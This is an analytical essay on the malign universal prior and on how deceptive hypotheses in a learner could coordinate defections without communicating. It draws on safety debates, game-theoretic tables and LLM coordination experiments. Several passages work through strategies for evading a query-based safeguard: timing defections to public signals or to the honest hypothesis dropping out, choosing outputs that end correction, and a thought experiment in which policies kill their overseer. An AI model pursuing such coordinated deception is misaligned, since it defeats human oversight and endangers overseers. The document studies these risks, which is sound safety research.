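The dispute over the malign universal prior is partly about whether simulated planners would get a large ratio. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu roughly estimates that 16 bytes might be enough to specify both a simple universe that produces planners and a way of reading its output, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The planners could concentrate on the predictors they care about. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that gives them a large weight, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest would multiply the planners' weight in the cases they target by a billion to a trillion.

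That advantage is about 30 to 40 bits, whereas the 16 bytes for the other universe are 128 bits. By these guesses, concentrating on important decisions wouldn't by itself offset the bits needed to describe the other universe. The simulators would also need to save bits elsewhere, most likely in the part of a hypothesis that identifies where in a universe the learner's data come from.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* examines this saving. Its author had thought that the universal prior simply reasons correctly, so that if it gave simulators serious weight, people should too. The author now accepts that the prior doesn't assume a computer is making the predictions, and so allows for data from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest hypothesis must therefore use bits to locate a predictor on an inhabited planet. Simulators who only want to influence decision-makers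 avoid needing most of these bits, but they need bits to specify their own physics. The author can't tell which number is larger, but argues that the location can't take many more bits than the physics. The simulators' physics produces intelligent life, so a program that already describes this physics needs few further bits to describe intelligence, which makes the predictor easy to locate. The saving could therefore give the simulators at most a small net advantage in bits.

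Another possible source of weight is the number of simulations. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior, since a predictor could conclude that it is probably in a simulation just because simulations outnumber real situations like its own. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comment by Wei Dai that applies similar reasoning to the universal prior. Dai imagined another universe with our physics, where a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of us. If each simulation takes about as many bits to specify as the real thing, the simulations would together outweigh reality by a trillion to one.

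Dai's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about bits. Picking out one of a trillion equally accessible simulations takes about 40 bits, so each has only a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have. As with padding, the large number cancels out. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the post's author denied that a trillion simulations would get a trillion times the weight of one. Dai's conclusion still holds if locating one particular simulation takes as few bits as locating the real predictor, but that depends on the same uncertain comparison as before.

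The simulators face other obstacles. Their universe has to produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. They need a lot of computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and they may have to coordinate with other simulators. They also lose weight whenever an important decision passes without the intervention their hypothesis predicted. Dai suggested they could avoid this by restarting their simulations from a version that matches everything observed so far. The reply was that a hypothesis also has to specify the moment of intervention, and moments that take few bits to specify become rare. The learner would eventually stop expecting interventions, though possibly only after many years. Both posts conclude that the problem probably has little practical importance, at least for now, but neither derives an upper limit on the combined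 weight.

A different prior might reduce the ratio. Kosoy proposed one that splits each hypothesis into a description of physics and a set of "bridge rules", which extract the learner's data from the simulated world. The prior would favour short descriptions of physics but allow the bridge rules many bits, as long as they were easy to compute. Simulators would then gain little from shorter bridge rules. Christiano worried that a planner could exploit any other flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect honest and deceptive hypotheses about equally, leaving the ratio roughly unchanged.

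Another option is to limit running time, which any practical learner has to do because no program can compute the universal prior exactly. A strict limit would exclude programs that simulate whole universes, which are short but extremely slow. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* preferred a learner restricted to programs below a fixed length and running time. Another replied that the limit would usually exclude an exact simulation of our own universe as well. The search might then settle on a program that contains a more efficient learner with a better prior, and if that learner had goals, it could wait any length of time before making a false prediction. If the limit removes the only hypothesis that is exactly right, deceptive ones can gain weight in the way Demski described.

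## How hypotheses that cannot communicate could settle on one moment

Deceptive hypotheses can win a vote only if enough of them defect at the same step. They can't arrange this in advance, because none of them receives messages from the others. People who can't communicate often coordinate anyway by choosing whatever they expect the others to choose. Planners inside deceptive hypotheses might choose a moment to defect in the same way.

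### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff, called a focal point or Schelling point. For example, two people might agree to meet on a certain day but forget to set a time. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11:40, but each may go at noon because it is the time the other is most likely to think of.

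*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, so players who choose at random succeed 1% of the time. Game theory alone doesn't help them choose, because every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither player could improve on by changing only their own choice. People still do much better than chance, because they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

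This works only if the players find the same things salient. Aharon and colleagues represent salience as a score that each player gives to each option. Players with the same scores and the same way of breaking ties will choose the same option. If option A stands out to one player and option B to their partner, they have no single focal point. Players with different scores can still succeed if one option has no equivalent. For example, if nine doors are plain and one has a window, the door with the window is the obvious choice even for players who disagree about which plain door is best.

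### How many must pick the same moment

Suppose each deceptive hypothesis picks one future step, matches the honest hypothesis until then, and defects at that step. In the running example, the deceptive hypotheses hold 80% of the weight. If a fraction $f$ of that weight defects at the same step, the wrong output wins the vote when

$$0.8f>0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f>0.625$$

More than 62.5% of the deceptive weight, or at least 51 of the eighty hypotheses, must therefore pick the same step. The threshold is this high because deceptive hypotheses waiting for a later step still predict the right output, so they vote with the honest one.

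In terms of the ratio $r$ between the combined deceptive weight and the honest weight, the requirement is

$$f>\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2r}$$

In the running example, $r$ is 4, which gives 62.5% again. Even if $r$ were $2^{100}$, which Christiano thought possible, slightly more than half of the deceptive weight would have to pick the same step. So a larger weight advantage doesn't remove the need to agree on a moment.

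Earlier defections do make the task easier. The 62.5% figure assumes that no deceptive hypothesis has defected yet, but a hypothesis that has already defected and failed no longer supports the right output. Let $b$ be the share of the original deceptive weight that picks the favourite moment, and $c$ the share that picks a later one. The wrong output then wins if

$$0.8b>0.2+0.8c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b>0.25+c$$

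If 20 of the 80 have already defected, for example, 41 of the other 60 are enough to win the vote. If every hypothesis that doesn't pick the favourite moment defects before it, 21 are enough. A late favourite moment is therefore easier to exploit than an early one, provided the learner has seen the right answers in between.

If each of the eighty hypotheses picked one of a hundred steps at random, the chance that 21 or more picked the same step would be less than one in $10^{20}$. They therefore need a focal point to defect together in large enough numbers.

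Suppose each deceptive hypothesis independently picks the focal point with the same probability, and otherwise picks a later moment. The table shows how the chance that the wrong output wins at the focal point depends on that probability. The combined deceptive weight is 80% in every column, but it is split among a different number of hypotheses in each.

| Chance that each picks the favourite moment | 2 hypotheses of 40% | 80 hypotheses of 1% | 8,000 hypotheses of 0.01% |
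|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.9% | Practically zero |
| 60% | 36% | 29% | 0.0002% |
| 65% | 42% | 64% | 99.9998% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% | Practically 100% |

Luck matters a great deal with two hypotheses but much less with 8,000, because the share that picks the favourite moment is then nearly always within a percentage point or two of the probability that each one picks it. With 8,000, a joint defection almost certainly fails if that probability is 60% and almost certainly succeeds if it is 65%. Dividing the same weight among more hypotheses makes the outcome depend almost entirely on whether the probability is high enough, but doesn't make a joint defection harder or easier in general.

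A deterministic program's code and the history determine the step at which it defects, so the choice isn't random. The popularity of a moment is the share of deceptive weight held by programs whose reasoning leads them to defect then. The probabilities in the table describe the uncertainty of someone who can't inspect the programs.

The hypotheses' choices may not be independent. If the eighty hypotheses contain variants of the same planner, one argument might convince all of them or none, so they could defect together even if no planner intends to coordinate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all of them find the same argument for the same step, and that otherwise they defect at different steps. The joint defection then succeeds about 30% of the time, whether there are eighty hypotheses or 8,000.

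### What deceptive hypotheses have in common

All the hypotheses receive the same history. A planner that knows it is inside one hypothesis of a Bayesian learner can therefore be sure that any other planner has seen the same events in the same order, which is more than two people trying to coordinate usually know about each other.

The deceptive hypotheses may also have similar models of the learner. Cohen noted in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that his learner's hypotheses only receive observations that come from queries, so they know when queries happen. He thought they could soon use this to work out whether the learner consults enough hypotheses to prevent a deception.

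But the history doesn't directly reveal the other hypotheses' weights, goals or plans. A planner has to infer these, perhaps by simulating other planners, and planners with different computing power may reach different conclusions.

One obvious moment for deceptive hypotheses to settle on is the decision with the highest stakes. Cohen argued that some times will always be especially good for defecting, so a decent fraction of deceptive hypotheses should make their false predictions at similar times. The learner would then eliminate that fraction quickly. Cohen expected the remaining difficulty to come from hypotheses that defect at random, moderately important moments.

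However, the decision with the highest stakes may be hard to recognise. Planners with different goals may disagree about which decision matters most. None of them knows what comes later, so a planner considering defection today must compare today's decision with its forecast of future ones. If one planner expects a better opportunity next year and another doesn't, they will defect at different steps even if they rank past decisions identically.

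Christiano objected that a popular moment to defect may also be a bad one. If so many hypotheses defect then that the learner is 99.99% likely to notice, any moment with a small chance of discovery is better. He compared the hypotheses to firms that can sell in many countries. Once competition has removed the profit from the most attractive countries, they are no longer the best places to sell. Cohen agreed, but explained that by better moments he had mainly meant those when acting on a false prediction has a greater effect on the world.

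The learner's decision rule determines how much this objection matters. Under a consensus rule, one defection is enough to cause a query, so a planner gains nothing from choosing a crowded moment unless the learner has stopped consulting every hypothesis that would disagree. Under weighted majority, only a crowded moment can work, and the most attractive decision becomes more attractive as more hypotheses pick it. (Whether a planner gains by joining the crowd is a further question.)

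If the signal to defect is a publicly visible event, a planner doesn't have to forecast when it will occur, because every hypothesis sees it at the same step. The planner still has to guess which event the others are waiting for, and a long history contains a huge number of events, most of which don't stand out. An event that can happen only once, and that any informed observer would notice, is a better candidate than one of many similar events.

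Hubinger described how a single model with access to text from the internet could use such events to decide when to defect. He said it could find out the year, whether anyone has factored a particular very large number, and whether other models are defecting. He was concerned that no realistic training process could stop a model from telling what stage it was at. The same information would also give several models a common signal.

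Kosoy proposed to remove the information by training a predictor only on artificial environments, each drawn at random from a simplicity prior, so that it would learn little about the real world during training. Hubinger doubted that such a predictor could compete with one trained on real data. Even if it could, the proposal would remove shared events only from the training data. Once the predictor began to receive real observations, any hypotheses it considered would again share a history.

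A third possible moment is the step at which the learner stops consulting the honest hypothesis, as in Hubinger's scenario. This step is a natural focal point because it matters to all deceptive hypotheses, whatever their goals.

Cohen set out how a planner might reason about when to defect. It would first use past observations to judge whether the honest hypothesis was among those the learner consulted. If so, it would consider whether the honest hypothesis would ever drop out, and if it would, wait for that. If the honest hypothesis would never drop out, there would be no safe moment to defect. The planner could then only settle for small shifts in probability, or wait in case the operators later let the learner consult fewer hypotheses.

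The honest hypothesis could drop out without visibly changing the learner's behaviour, because all the leading hypotheses continue to make the same predictions. A planner would have to estimate the relevant weights, and might be several steps early or late. But the remaining hypotheses must all defect at the same step, because any disagreement among them causes a query. Planners might therefore use the honest hypothesis's departure to decide that defection has become safe, and then wait to defect until an event they can all see.

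### Agreeing on the wrong output

With more than two possible outputs, deceptive hypotheses must agree on what to predict as well as when. Hypotheses with different goals need different false predictions, as Cohen pointed out in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, so their vote could split.

Suppose the eighty deceptive hypotheses all defect at the same step but pursue five different goals, with sixteen hypotheses for each goal. Each of the five false outputs has 16% of the weight, while the right output has 20%. A learner that picks the output with the most weight therefore answers correctly, even though the false outputs have 80% of the weight in total. All eighty deceptive hypotheses are then eliminated because their predictions don't match the right answer.

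Suppose the deceptive hypotheses hold 80% of the weight and the honest one holds 20%. If the deceptive hypotheses split into four equal groups, each group would tie with the honest one, while three equal groups would have almost 27% each and could win. In general, $k$ equal groups can outvote the honest hypothesis only if $k$ is less than $r$, the ratio of deceptive to honest weight. Vote splitting is therefore a good defence only when that ratio is small. At a ratio of $2^{100}$, each of a billion equal groups would still far outweigh the honest hypothesis.

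Timing and output can be combined in one condition. Let $f$ again be the fraction of the deceptive weight that defects at the favourite moment, assuming that none has defected earlier, and let $g$ be the fraction of those defectors that choose the most popular false output. This output has weight $0.8fg$. The right output has the honest hypothesis's 20% plus the weight of everyone still waiting, for a total of $1-0.8f$. The false output therefore wins if

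$$f(1+g)>1.25$$

If all the defectors give the same false output, $g$ is 1 and $f$ must exceed 62.5%, as before. If all eighty defect at the same moment, $f$ is 1 and $g$ need only exceed 25%. If 64 of the eighty defect, at least 37 of them must give the same false output. Defectors that give a different false output still help a little, because their weight no longer supports the correct one.

Cohen noted that deceptive hypotheses could be well represented in a universal prior because their goals are so varied. But if their combined weight is spread over many different goals, the share behind any one goal may be small, which would make it less likely that one false output could win.

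This protection depends on the decision rule. A learner that samples one hypothesis at random has an 80% chance of picking one of the eighty defectors, whether they all give the same false output or eighty different ones. The protection also depends on whether different goals require different false predictions.

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, described a case in which they don't. His thought experiment in the same discussion uses a set of policies, each with its own reward function. They all use the same predictor of the world, and each picks the action it expects to earn the most reward over time. One is the policy of the human demonstrator, who works alone with the agent and will smash it with a hammer if it misbehaves.

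While the demonstrator is watching, every policy takes the action the demonstrator expects, because being smashed would prevent it from earning its reward. But the predictor forecasts a time when the demonstrator will be distracted enough for the agent to kill them with a single action and have a plausible excuse afterwards. At that time, every policy except the demonstrator's takes this action. These policies diverge only from the next step, when each is free to pursue its own goal.

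Policies with different goals can therefore share a first step even if their later steps differ, because removing a person who could intervene is useful for almost any goal that the person would oppose. Holtman left open whether any of the policies could then achieve its goal, but the shared step would already have caused harm. Cohen called the thought experiment "perfectly reasonable" and agreed with Holtman that the agent would ask for help at the crucial step if it was still consulting the demonstrator's policy.

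The example solves both coordination problems, but largely because of Holtman's assumptions. All the policies use the same predictor, so they all expect the opportunity at the same time. With separately learned predictors, they might disagree about when the demonstrator would be distracted enough, and a more patient or cautious policy might wait for a safer opportunity. The example also has only one action that removes the demonstrator. If there were several, the policies would have to agree on one, and the vote could split again.

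Still, choosing among a few ways to take the same first step is much easier than choosing among the final aims of every possible planner. Cohen's argument is strongest for decisions where a false prediction directly determines a lasting outcome, such as which of five projects receives all the funding. It is weakest where one output would let the deceptive hypotheses escape correction, because they could agree on that output first and disagree about their final aims later.

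### Experiments on matching without communication

Nobody has tested coordination among deceptive hypotheses, but researchers have tested people and language models in similar games. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published a classic experimental study of matching games in 1994. They and Nicholas Bardsley later ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, published in 2010. Aharon and colleagues compared those results with the choices of more than 20 language models.

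Around 50 people took part in the human experiments. The experiments in each city used fourteen questions, each with a short list of possible answers, and three instructions. Under "pick", participants simply chose an answer. Under "guess", they tried to guess what a randomly assigned partner had chosen. Under "coordinate", they and their partner tried to give the same answer. Aharon and colleagues put the same questions to the models, 90 times each, with the answers in three random orders.

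The score is the chance that two randomly selected participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of possible answers. Random choice would produce a score of 1, and with five possible answers a score of 5 means everyone agreed. The table gives the average scores for people, three versions of Meta's Llama model and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

| City and group | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
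|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People agreed barely more often than chance when they chose for themselves, but much more often when the experimenters told them to match. This limits what the results imply for deceptive hypotheses, because nobody tells them to match. The participants were also separate agents who knew that they had a partner, what the options were, and that matching would earn both of them a reward. A planner inside a hypothesis would have to work out that other planners existed and that acting together could help.

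The models, by contrast, scored about as high under "pick" as under "coordinate", so most of their agreement didn't come from trying to match. Models with similar training tend to give similar answers. If deceptive hypotheses also resembled each other closely, they might pick the same moment without trying to coordinate.

The scores measure agreement between pairs, whereas a joint defection requires more than 62.5% of the deceptive weight to be on one option. For questions with five answers, a score above about 2.66 guarantees that more than 62.5% of participants chose the most common answer, and a score below about 2.13 rules it out. People in Nottingham averaged 2.18 under "coordinate", only just above the lower limit, so an ordinary question would probably not have produced a large enough group.

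Scores varied widely between questions. One question in Nottingham offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People who were trying to match scored 4.33, which means that about 93% of them chose money. When people picked a prize for themselves, the score was only 1.46, so at most about half can have chosen the same one. Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match scored 2.88, which implies that roughly 70% to 75% chose Florida. In the matching task, both money and Florida would have been popular enough for a joint defection in the running example.

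These questions were easier than the timing game in one way, because participants chose from five listed answers, while a deceptive hypothesis may have to choose from thousands of future steps. But they were harder in another way. Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose the first answer listed, which works poorly when the order varies. Deceptive hypotheses all see the same history in the same order, so a simple convention, such as defecting at the first step of a certain kind, would work better for them.

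The experiments also give some reason to doubt that cleverer planners would coordinate better. Making GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reason for longer didn't improve its scores and sometimes lowered them. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who guessed a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned at length about what a person from Nottingham would choose, it often answered 1978, the year the city's football club won the league. Longer reasoning can produce more reasons for an option to stand out, and each reason may favour a different option.

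Mixing different kinds of participant had a similar effect. When Aharon and colleagues combined the human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the score in the "coordinate" condition was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. A population of deceptive hypotheses could be even more varied, since some might simulate minds that evolved in other universes. The hypotheses would have the same facts from their shared history, but they might disagree about which ones were remarkable.

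A common point of reference can partly make up for this. When the prompt told the models they were in the participants' city and should choose as a local would, the Qwen score under "coordinate" rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam, but only from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. With the same prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time on a question about times of the week, scoring 4.74. A planner that believed the others were modelling the same human operator might choose the moment that would stand out to that person rather than to itself.

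All these questions gave both partners the same reward for matching. Deceptive hypotheses with different goals would have partly opposed interests, as the players do in the Bargaining Table, another game that Aharon and colleagues examined. Two players see several disks of different values, and each independently assigns every disk to one of the players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it.

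The 93 university students who played were partly successful at coordinating. The disks were worth 104 points across the ten games, and pairs of students earned a total of about 51. This implies they agreed on disks worth about 64% of the total value, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Two completely greedy players would never have agreed and would have lost about 42 points between them. The students could use the board to coordinate, for instance by giving each disk to the nearer player, but hypotheses with different goals might have no comparable rule for deciding whose false prediction to support.

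## Whether deceptive hypotheses would gain from acting together

Even if a planner can predict when the others will defect, it may still do better by letting them defect without it. Cohen and Hubinger debated this in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, first for hypotheses that take turns and then for hypotheses that defect all at once. Cohen's main argument is strong against taking turns, but much of it fails when the hypotheses need each other's votes.

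In game theory, "defecting" usually means refusing to cooperate, and Cohen and Hubinger sometimes used the word that way. Here, it still means deliberately making a wrong prediction, and a hypothesis that benefits from the others' cooperation without contributing is called a free rider.

### Wearing out the trusted person

The exchange began with Christiano's example in which bad hypotheses take turns forcing queries, so that every decision requires one. Cohen replied that many of them should err at the same important moments. Christiano thought hypotheses that had survived a long selection would be too competent to do this. He said a competent deceptive model errs very rarely, probably much less than once in any feasible training run, and he doubted that 99% of smart ones would make such a mistake.

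Cohen answered that a competent hypothesis could also have a good reason to defect when many others do. Some steps matter more than others, so a hypothesis gives something up by moving to a step where fewer defect. Spreading out defections uses up the trusted person's capacity to answer queries, which is a public good for the group because members benefit whether or not they contributed. But a hypothesis that has defected and lost its weight never benefits from this.

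In another comment, Cohen compared such hypotheses to soldiers who charge the enemy to certain death so that those behind them can win. He asked which models would ever volunteer, since the sacrifice would help only if the operators, after answering a huge number of queries, quietly let the learner consult fewer hypotheses.

An example with invented payoffs shows the problem. Suppose the learner consults all 81 hypotheses in the running example. If the operators relax this rule after 40 queries, the remaining deceptive hypotheses can succeed, which is worth 10 to each. If the operators never relax it, each surviving deceptive hypothesis still has some chance of a later opportunity, and that chance is worth 1. A hypothesis that volunteers to defect early causes a query and loses all its weight, so it gets 0.

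| Choice of one hypothesis | Fewer than 39 others volunteer | Exactly 39 others volunteer | 40 or more others volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Waiting is better in every column, even when one more volunteer would be enough. If all eighty therefore wait, they get 80 in total, whereas if 40 had volunteered, the other 40 would have received 400.

Hubinger objected that this assumed deceptive models were bad at coordinating, and he saw no reason why they couldn't solve the problem. Cohen replied that the models act only once and don't interact causally, so none can reward or punish another. When any two cooperate, a third that doesn't cooperate benefits just as much. Such free riders are certain to exist, because one can write them down as programs. A cooperative model would therefore have to help free riders as well as cooperators, which Cohen considered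 a bad move under any decision theory.

### Hypotheses built to cooperate

Hubinger pointed out that one can also specify deceptive hypotheses that cooperate with each other, whether or not their decision theory is reasonable. He expected these cooperators to outcompete the free riders over time and then all defect.

Cohen replied that a hypothesis can exist without having much weight. He was thinking of planners that arise naturally when a short program describes a simple universe. If such a planner wouldn't cooperate by default, making it cooperate would take extra bits, which would reduce the program's weight. He added that he had claimed only that the existence of free riders would spoil cooperation, and had made no claim about how much weight they have.

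How much the extra bits matter depends on the ratio of deceptive to honest weight. In the running example, two extra bits per hypothesis would cut the deceptive weight to a quarter, making it equal to the honest weight, so the deceptive hypotheses could not win a vote. If the ratio were $2^{100}$, even 50 extra bits each would leave the deceptive hypotheses with $2^{50}$ times the weight of the honest one.

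Cohen also doubted that cooperators would outcompete anyone, because that would require them to get a larger share of the gains from cooperation than free riders do. He compared them to people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen but lose it to others who eat it when it is almost ripe.

Hubinger's claim makes more sense as a claim about weight, whereas Cohen compares gains. Patient hypotheses outlast impatient ones because a checked error eliminates a deterministic hypothesis even if its deception succeeded. If 40 of the 80 deceptive hypotheses defect one at a time while the other 40 wait, the patient group's share of the weight rises from 40% to about 67%. But the honest hypothesis's share also rises, from 20% to about 33%, so the patient group still has twice its weight and is no closer to displacing it.

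Whether a deceptive hypothesis can gain by defecting before the others depends on the decision rule. Under weighted majority, a hypothesis with 1% of the weight gets nothing by defecting alone. If the learner instead samples a hypothesis at every step, the first defector has a 1% chance of controlling the output. Later defectors have better odds at their own step, but if a single success decides the outcome, they get a turn only if all the earlier ones have failed. These effects cancel, so every defector has a 1% chance overall and gains no advantage by going early.

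Hubinger then turned to his scenario of simultaneous defection. Cohen noted that the thread had started with models that separate their defections, and suggested moving on. He also doubted that the learner would stop consulting the true model if the operators set alpha well. Neither worked out whether his free-rider argument applies to a joint defection.

### Winning a vote together

Suppose a learner uses weighted majority, the honest hypothesis has 40% of the weight, and two deceptive ones have 30% each and benefit from the same false output. Neither deceptive hypothesis can outvote the honest one alone, even after the other has been removed, but together they win by 60 to 40. As before, a successful defection is worth 10 to a deceptive hypothesis, keeping its weight is worth 1, and a failed defection is worth 0.

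| Choice of one hypothesis | The other joins | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |

Each hypothesis now does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, because each player is willing to join if it is sure enough that the other will. With these payoffs, a hypothesis should join if it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to do so. If waiting were worth 8 instead of 1, because better opportunities were coming, the hypothesis would need to be more than 80% sure.

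The volunteers in the earlier game lose their weight before the benefit arrives, but models that join a successful vote benefit at the step when they defect. These models don't need to sacrifice anything or be able to reward and punish each other, so Cohen's point that the models act only once is a much weaker objection here.

Free riding can return when the group has more votes than it needs. In the running example, 51 of the 80 must join, so each hypothesis's payoff depends on how many of the other 79 join.

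| Choice of one hypothesis | 49 or fewer others join | Exactly 50 others join | 51 or more others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 11 |

In the last column, a hypothesis that waits gets the shared result and keeps its weight. If all eighty were going to join, each would do better by staying out. The only stable outcomes are that none join or exactly 51 do. With 51, each member's vote is decisive, so none gains by leaving.

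Joining brings a gain of 9 if the vote is decisive and a loss of 1 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive exceeds 10%. If the others decide independently and each joins with the same probability, this chance is at most about 9.3%, and with 8,000 hypotheses it is at most about 0.9%. A planner that thinks the others decide independently would therefore stay out, even if it wanted the joint defection to succeed.

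This result depends on weight still being useful after a successful defection. If the false output ended all further correction, for example by disabling the people who check the answers, a free rider would get 10 in the last column instead of 11. A hypothesis would then lose nothing by joining a defection that was going to succeed anyway, and all eighty joining would also be stable. The incentive to free ride is therefore weakest for the most damaging outputs.

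### Avoiding crowded moments

Christiano's argument that competent hypotheses avoid moments when discovery is almost certain began as an objection to Cohen's optimism. He said that if crowding made every deception likely to fail, competent deceptive models wouldn't choose those moments, so the argument for optimism would defeat itself. Cohen asked whether a race to the bottom could destroy all value for those involved. He suggested that by Christiano's logic, firms would never lower their prices to marginal cost, because doing so destroys all profit. Christiano answered with his comparison to firms that can choose among many countries.

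Cohen accepted this but thought his own point still held. Defecting at the same step might have advantages and disadvantages for the models, but he didn't count the help it gives the operators as a disadvantage, because no model has the goal of making things harder for them. He wasn't sure that defecting together makes discovery more likely. If it does, the models would weigh that risk against the greater value of defecting at some moments.

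Even with such a balance, many hypotheses can still choose the same moment. Suppose each of 80 hypotheses must choose between the best moment to defect, where success is worth 10, and the next best, where it is worth 5. If $n$ hypotheses choose the same moment, let their chance of escaping notice be $1-n/80$. The choices are stable when 53 hypotheses take the best moment, for an expected value of about 3.4 each, and 27 take the other, for about 3.3 each, because any hypothesis that switched would do worse. The risk of being noticed leads about a third of the hypotheses to choose the second moment, but the rest still defect at the same step.

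Christiano also tried to show how much harm competent models could do by spreading out. Suppose the learner is willing to make a billion queries, there are a billion competent deceptive models, and the operators lose whatever the models gain. In his view, the operators must then lose at least as much as they would from the billionth-best opportunity for deception. Otherwise, some model could have taken a better opportunity, one where the learner wouldn't have made a query.

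He then adjusted the argument for queries that are random from the models' point of view. With two billion models, at least one of the two billion best opportunities has no more than a 50% chance of a query. The operators should therefore expect at least half the harm that the two-billionth-best opportunity would cause. He acknowledged that the argument wasn't fully formal, because it assumes that no single model has much influence on when the learner makes queries.

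Cohen disagreed about the order of moves. The deceptive models choose first, and their disagreement with the honest model triggers the query, so his learner doesn't have to guess which steps are dangerous and save its queries for them.

Suppose 80 deceptive hypotheses each choose a different step at which to defect. A learner that had to schedule 60 queries in advance would make no query at 20 or more of those steps. A learner that consults all 81 hypotheses, including the honest one, would query at all 80. The remaining danger is that the trusted person refuses to answer the last 20 queries. Cohen said he thought in terms of the long-run percentage of steps with queries, not the total. By that measure, 80 queries over a very long period could be acceptable.

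Their disagreement is therefore mostly about learners that ask for help, since light hypotheses facing a vote need a crowd.

### Preferring another hypothesis to failure

The payoffs so far are based on the assumption that a hypothesis cares only about its own success. Ofer, a commenter, questioned this assumption in a reply to the exchange between Cohen and Hubinger. He argued that deceptive models might coordinate even without a mechanism for cooperation, because their interests partly overlap. For example, a model might have a 0.1% chance of seizing control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. It might prefer that some other deceptive model seize control for certain.

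The overlap needn't be large. If the end of the experiment is worth nothing to the model, it should prefer the other model's success as long as it values that success at more than a thousandth of its own.

Overlapping interests would also change the volunteer game. Suppose a volunteer values the survivors' success at a fraction $s$ of its own. When its sacrifice is decisive, it gets $10s$ instead of 0, which is better than the 1 it would get by waiting if $s$ is above 0.1. If survival were worth only 0.01, so that waiting was almost hopeless, the threshold would fall to 0.001, as in Ofer's example. But when enough others have volunteered, waiting is still better for any $s$ below 1. So shared interests can produce the last volunteer the group needs, but they don't remove the incentive to let others volunteer.

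Cohen thought that some models would reason as Ofer described, but their total weight would be much lower. He had in mind agents in simulated worlds with more or less random goals. Such an agent would probably find very little of value in our world, whether people or another random deceptive model shaped it, so it would have little reason to give up anything for the other model's sake.

His answer corrects the assumption that failure is worth nothing. The agent's choice depends on how much more it values a world controlled by the other model than one controlled by people. If both are nearly worthless to it, the difference may be too small to matter. The difference could even be negative, in which case the agent would do better to keep predicting correctly and vote against the defection.

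Ofer, however, had asked about huge neural networks that were trained to imitate people and ended up with goals about the state of our universe. Cohen's answer is less convincing for these, because networks trained on the same demonstrations could develop similar goals, or at least goals that concern the same world. Neither Ofer nor Cohen offered evidence about how similar the goals would be.

### Bargaining towards a compromise

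Hypotheses with different goals could also agree to pursue a mixture of them. This idea came up in arguments about the universal prior, where the agents making the agreement would be civilisations that simulate our universe. One critic thought such civilisations would gain little influence, because they would be competing with many others whose values oppose theirs. The critic added that they might prefer to use their computing power for something else, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

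A defender of the malign-prior argument replied that the objection undermines itself. When few civilisations manipulate the prior, each gets a lot of influence, so others have a reason to start. Returns are low only once manipulators already hold most of the weight. For example, suppose complete influence is worth 100, manipulating the prior takes resources worth 1, and each manipulating civilisation gets as much weight as the honest hypothesis. If $n$ civilisations do this, each has a share of $1/(n+1)$, so new ones can at least break even until there are 99, which together hold 99% of the weight.

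The same defender expected the civilisations to agree to use their influence to promote compromise values, but acknowledged that this was a minority view. Xu relies on a similar assumption in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* when suggesting that groups with opposed preferences could coordinate.

A compromise could change the result of a vote. Five equal groups that each back a different false output would lose with 16% of the vote each, but a single compromise output backed by all five would get 80%. Even if the compromise gave each group only a fifth of what it wanted, that would be better than losing.

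However, under a rule that follows the output with the most weight, two groups are enough to beat the honest hypothesis, by 32 to 20. There are ten possible pairs, and a group left out of one pair could offer better terms to either member. Groups that can't communicate would have to guess which bargain the others had in mind. A compromise among all five may be the easiest to guess, but only if they agree on how to divide the benefits. Groups with more weight might expect a larger share.

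Agreements between parties that can't affect each other are called acausal. Each party works out what the other would accept and does its own part without receiving any message. *Acausal normalcy* points out that the parties don't need to simulate each other, because they can write arguments or formal proofs about each other instead, which takes much less computation.

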